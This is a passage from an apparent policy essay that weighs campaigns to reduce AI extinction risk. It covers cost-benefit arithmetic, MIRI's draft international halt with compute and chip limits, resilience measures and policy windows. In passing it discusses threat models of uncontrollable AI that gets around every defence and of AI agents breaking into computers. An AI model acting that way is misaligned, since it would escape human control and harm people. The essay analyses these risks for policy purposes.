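The benefit of a campaign depends on how much it changes a measure's chance of adoption. Suppose the weaker measure already has many supporters, so a year's work would raise its chance from 55% to 60%, while the same work would raise the strong measure's chance from 3% to 5%. The work would add 0.01 points of expected safety if spent on the weaker measure and 0.02 if spent on the strong one, so the strong measure is the better cause even though it is less likely to pass.

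Passing one law also affects the next. A weak law can make a stronger one easier to pass, as the first limits on CFCs did. It can also block a stronger one, for example if Congress overrides state rules and then loses interest. But even if passing the weaker measure ruled out the strong one forever, refusing it would make sense only if the strong one had more than a 20% chance of passing later.

The calculation also takes for granted that the weaker measure does a fifth of the work. Some risks fall only once a measure passes a threshold. If five developers could each build an AI that nobody can control, a law that stops four of them may achieve very little. Someone who thinks there is a 58% chance that the weaker measure would do nothing at all, while the strong one would still work, should rate the two equally:

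0.12 × (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.05 points

Much of the disagreement between advocates is about this threshold.

### Asking only for what citizens would pay for

Shulman and Thornley think advocates should ask governments to fund every measure that passes a cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for out of moral concern, and nothing beyond that. They call the second part "altruistic willingness to pay". It could fund refuges, where a small group might survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. Refuges would save too few people now alive to pass an ordinary test. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, the government could spend:

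$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year

Shulman and Thornley say this is enough to build extensive refuges. Counting such concern has some precedent. The US Justice Department once considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and noted that even pennies per person would justify the rule.

A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would go much further. Governments might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a tiny risk, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject such burdens. They also argue that the extra spending would add little safety, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further measures would overlap with them.

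To illustrate the overlap, they suppose a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a wastewater monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25.

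This is convincing for pandemics, where many cheap measures are available. For AI, it depends on whether safety research works. If it doesn't, the cheap measures may leave most of the danger, and a costly restriction could still reduce it a lot.

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to keep to this limit in private too, and even after governments have funded all the cheap measures. This is partly out of respect for other citizens' preferences. They also worry that people who suspect longtermists of planning heavy sacrifices will shut them out of politics altogether. But radical demands could also help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group's tactics could raise support for a moderate group in the same movement, but its demands did not. This gives little reason to expect that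 calling for a halt would raise support for a bill on audits.

A commenter on the paper objected that cost-benefit analysis matters to civil servants, who have to apply it, but very little to voters or politicians, many of whom find it boring or even repellent. Past cases support this. A favourable study helped the case for CFC controls inside the Reagan administration, while Congress turned down a pandemic programme with a good benefit-cost ratio. The reply was that advocates should use the analysis to decide what to ask for, and can use other arguments to win support for it. This seems right, though it means that a favourable cost-benefit result is weak evidence that a measure will pass a legislature.

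The rule also allows much less spending in smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and its government values a life at roughly £2 million. With Shulman and Thornley's other cautious inputs, their package would be worth about $50 billion to Britain, an eighth of what the package costs. British advocates who followed the rule would have to propose a much cheaper plan or one that shares the cost among several countries.

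The rule does not always favour mild measures either. On the earlier estimates, even a ten-year delay to superintelligence would benefit people now alive if the risk from developing it at full speed were high enough. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can accept Shulman and Thornley's method and still conclude that governments should stop its development.

### The case for an international halt

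In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Developers train AI systems instead of programming them, so they can't write in the goals they want, and they would get no second attempt after a fatal mistake. On their view, cheaper measures fail however easily they pass, because everyone still dies if one developer goes ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares would like AI chips to have kill switches, for instance, but say that these wouldn't solve the problem alone, since there may be no warning before it is too late to use them.

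Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what a halt would involve. They also work at MIRI. Their draft agreement has these main terms:

- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.
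- **Chips.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Countries ban research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** The United States and China lead a coalition and check each other's compliance. Members can impose sanctions on countries that carry on and, as MIRI's *Summary* explains, use narrow cyber or military operations against their facilities as a last resort.

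People could keep using existing AI, but the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up valuable technology and the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They say a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

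They also say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think a halt is possible. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on their book's website, points out that governments already restrict nuclear fuel, new drugs and house building, often too much in the authors' opinion. It adds that most people would hardly notice a ban, since they don't own dozens of advanced AI chips, and that medical AI could be exempted. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that leaders who understood the danger would join to save their own lives, and that a coalition of great powers could deter the rest, much as countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for eighty years.

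Some objections to this are weak. Miotti (2026) called for a similar ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A reply in the same magazine, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. But the draft agreement restricts chips and training runs, which do exist, and biologists called for a stop to mirror bacteria long before anyone could make them.

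A more serious objection is that a lasting halt requires several governments to become far more worried than most experts are, and to stay that worried for decades while no catastrophe occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some country might be reckless enough to try to build superintelligence if leaders believed it had a 95% chance of bringing them wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Those odds are close to what the median researcher in surveys believes. The threat of force doesn't remove this difficulty. The United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and similar strikes on a nuclear power could start the kind of war that people also want to prevent.

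Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% risk of extinction is far higher than the risk governments accept from nuclear power stations. That is a good argument for caution, but it is less effective with a government that expects its rivals to cheat, or one that expects AI to save many of its citizens' lives.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the lack of belief in the risk of extinction is what needs to change. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they say that campaigners who talk about job losses or data centres' water use to hide their fear of extinction are being dishonest, and that people notice. Support for a halt has grown. In late 2025, tens of thousands signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

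How likely a halt has to be before it is worth pursuing depends on the alternative. Suppose that a halt would remove 80% of the risk from AI, and that a package of milder measures has a 60% chance of adoption.

| Share of AI risk the milder package removes | Chance of adoption at which a halt is equally good |
|---|---|
| 40% | 30% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 0.75% |
| 0% | any chance at all |

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected pragmatic measures to remove roughly the share of the risk in the top row, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is close to the bottom row. The size of the risk cancels out of the comparison, so two people who put it at 5% and 50% could agree on which campaign would prevent more of it, though they might disagree about whether a halt is worth its economic cost.

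### Measures that help whoever is right

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply reliable numbers for a table like this. They prefer measures that build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a powerful tool whose largest effects will take decades to spread, which would give institutions time to adapt.

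Most of the measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would do some good even if the extinction risk from AI were zero. Wastewater monitoring, protective equipment and faster vaccines would help against natural viruses as well as those designed with AI. Fixing software flaws and keeping backups would limit the damage from criminals and from AI agents that break into computers by accident. A hospital that can work offline for a week is useful whatever caused the outage.

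Resilience works when people survive the initial attack or accident and have time to respond. It would do much less against an AI that could get around every defence, or a government that used AI to take permanent control of the institutions meant to restrain it. If half the risk came from attacks and accidents that defenders could contain, and half from losing control of an AI system they couldn't stop, resilience measures that halved the first kind would remove a quarter of the total. If nearly all the risk is of the second kind, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the same measures would remove almost none of it.

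Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting who can build advanced AI makes society less resilient, because defenders have fewer tools and everyone depends on a few systems. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on openly available models, but it hardly applies to incident reporting or pre-release testing, which give defenders more information.

A measure that suits people with very different beliefs ought to be easier to pass, but it may still lack anyone who badly wants it. Pandemic preparedness is a good example, and Congress declined to fund most of it.

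### Being ready when the chance comes

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why proposals can wait for years and then pass quickly. He described three "streams" that run largely independently: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a change of government gives advocates a chance to join the three. It usually closes soon, because attention moves on, officials feel they have done enough, or nobody has a workable proposal.

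The ozone hole opened such a policy window, and by then chemists had begun to develop substitutes for CFCs. After September 11, Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks, including surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Acting this quickly favours measures that are ready, which may not be the most effective ones. Covid-19 drew attention to a problem for which specialists had many proposals, but the political conditions for adopting them were missing.

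The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 made the problem visible, and companies called for new laws. But the proposals were less ready, and there was still no bill for Amodei's waiting period. The new Congress meeting in January 2027 will be a more predictable opportunity to pass legislation than another accident.

Preparation matters most for costly measures, since they have little chance of passing in ordinary times. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a crisis within ten years that makes strong measures easier to pass. In a crisis, a strong measure has a 25% chance of passing if it is ready and 5% if it isn't. Without a crisis, it has a 1% chance either way.

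ready: 30% × 25% + 70% × 1% = 8.2%

not ready: 30% × 5% + 70% × 1% = 2.2%

Being ready adds six percentage points, so if the measure would bring the United States a net gain of $1.5 trillion, as in the first example, preparing it is worth about $90 billion. Drafting a treaty, training inspectors and testing ways to verify what chips are doing would cost a tiny fraction of that. Preparing doesn't commit a country to a halt, so people who oppose one today could still support the preparation in case the evidence gets worse. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for when leaders decide to act, and they propose building up to their full agreement in stages.

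Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous, because humanity might not recover from the first disaster, or the disaster might frighten governments into racing harder to develop the technology. *Chapter 13*, a set of answers on the book's website, advises against waiting because nobody knows at what point AI becomes uncontrollable.

A halt may also become harder to enforce while its supporters wait. An article in Persuasion argues that monitoring is possible now because building the most advanced AI takes an enormous industrial effort, but that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If a crisis raised a halt's chance of adoption from 5% to 20%, but by then the halt could cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points instead of 1, its expected value would fall from 0.05 points to 0.04. Tracking advanced chips from now on would slow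 that decline, and governments could start without agreeing on whether they will ever need a halt.
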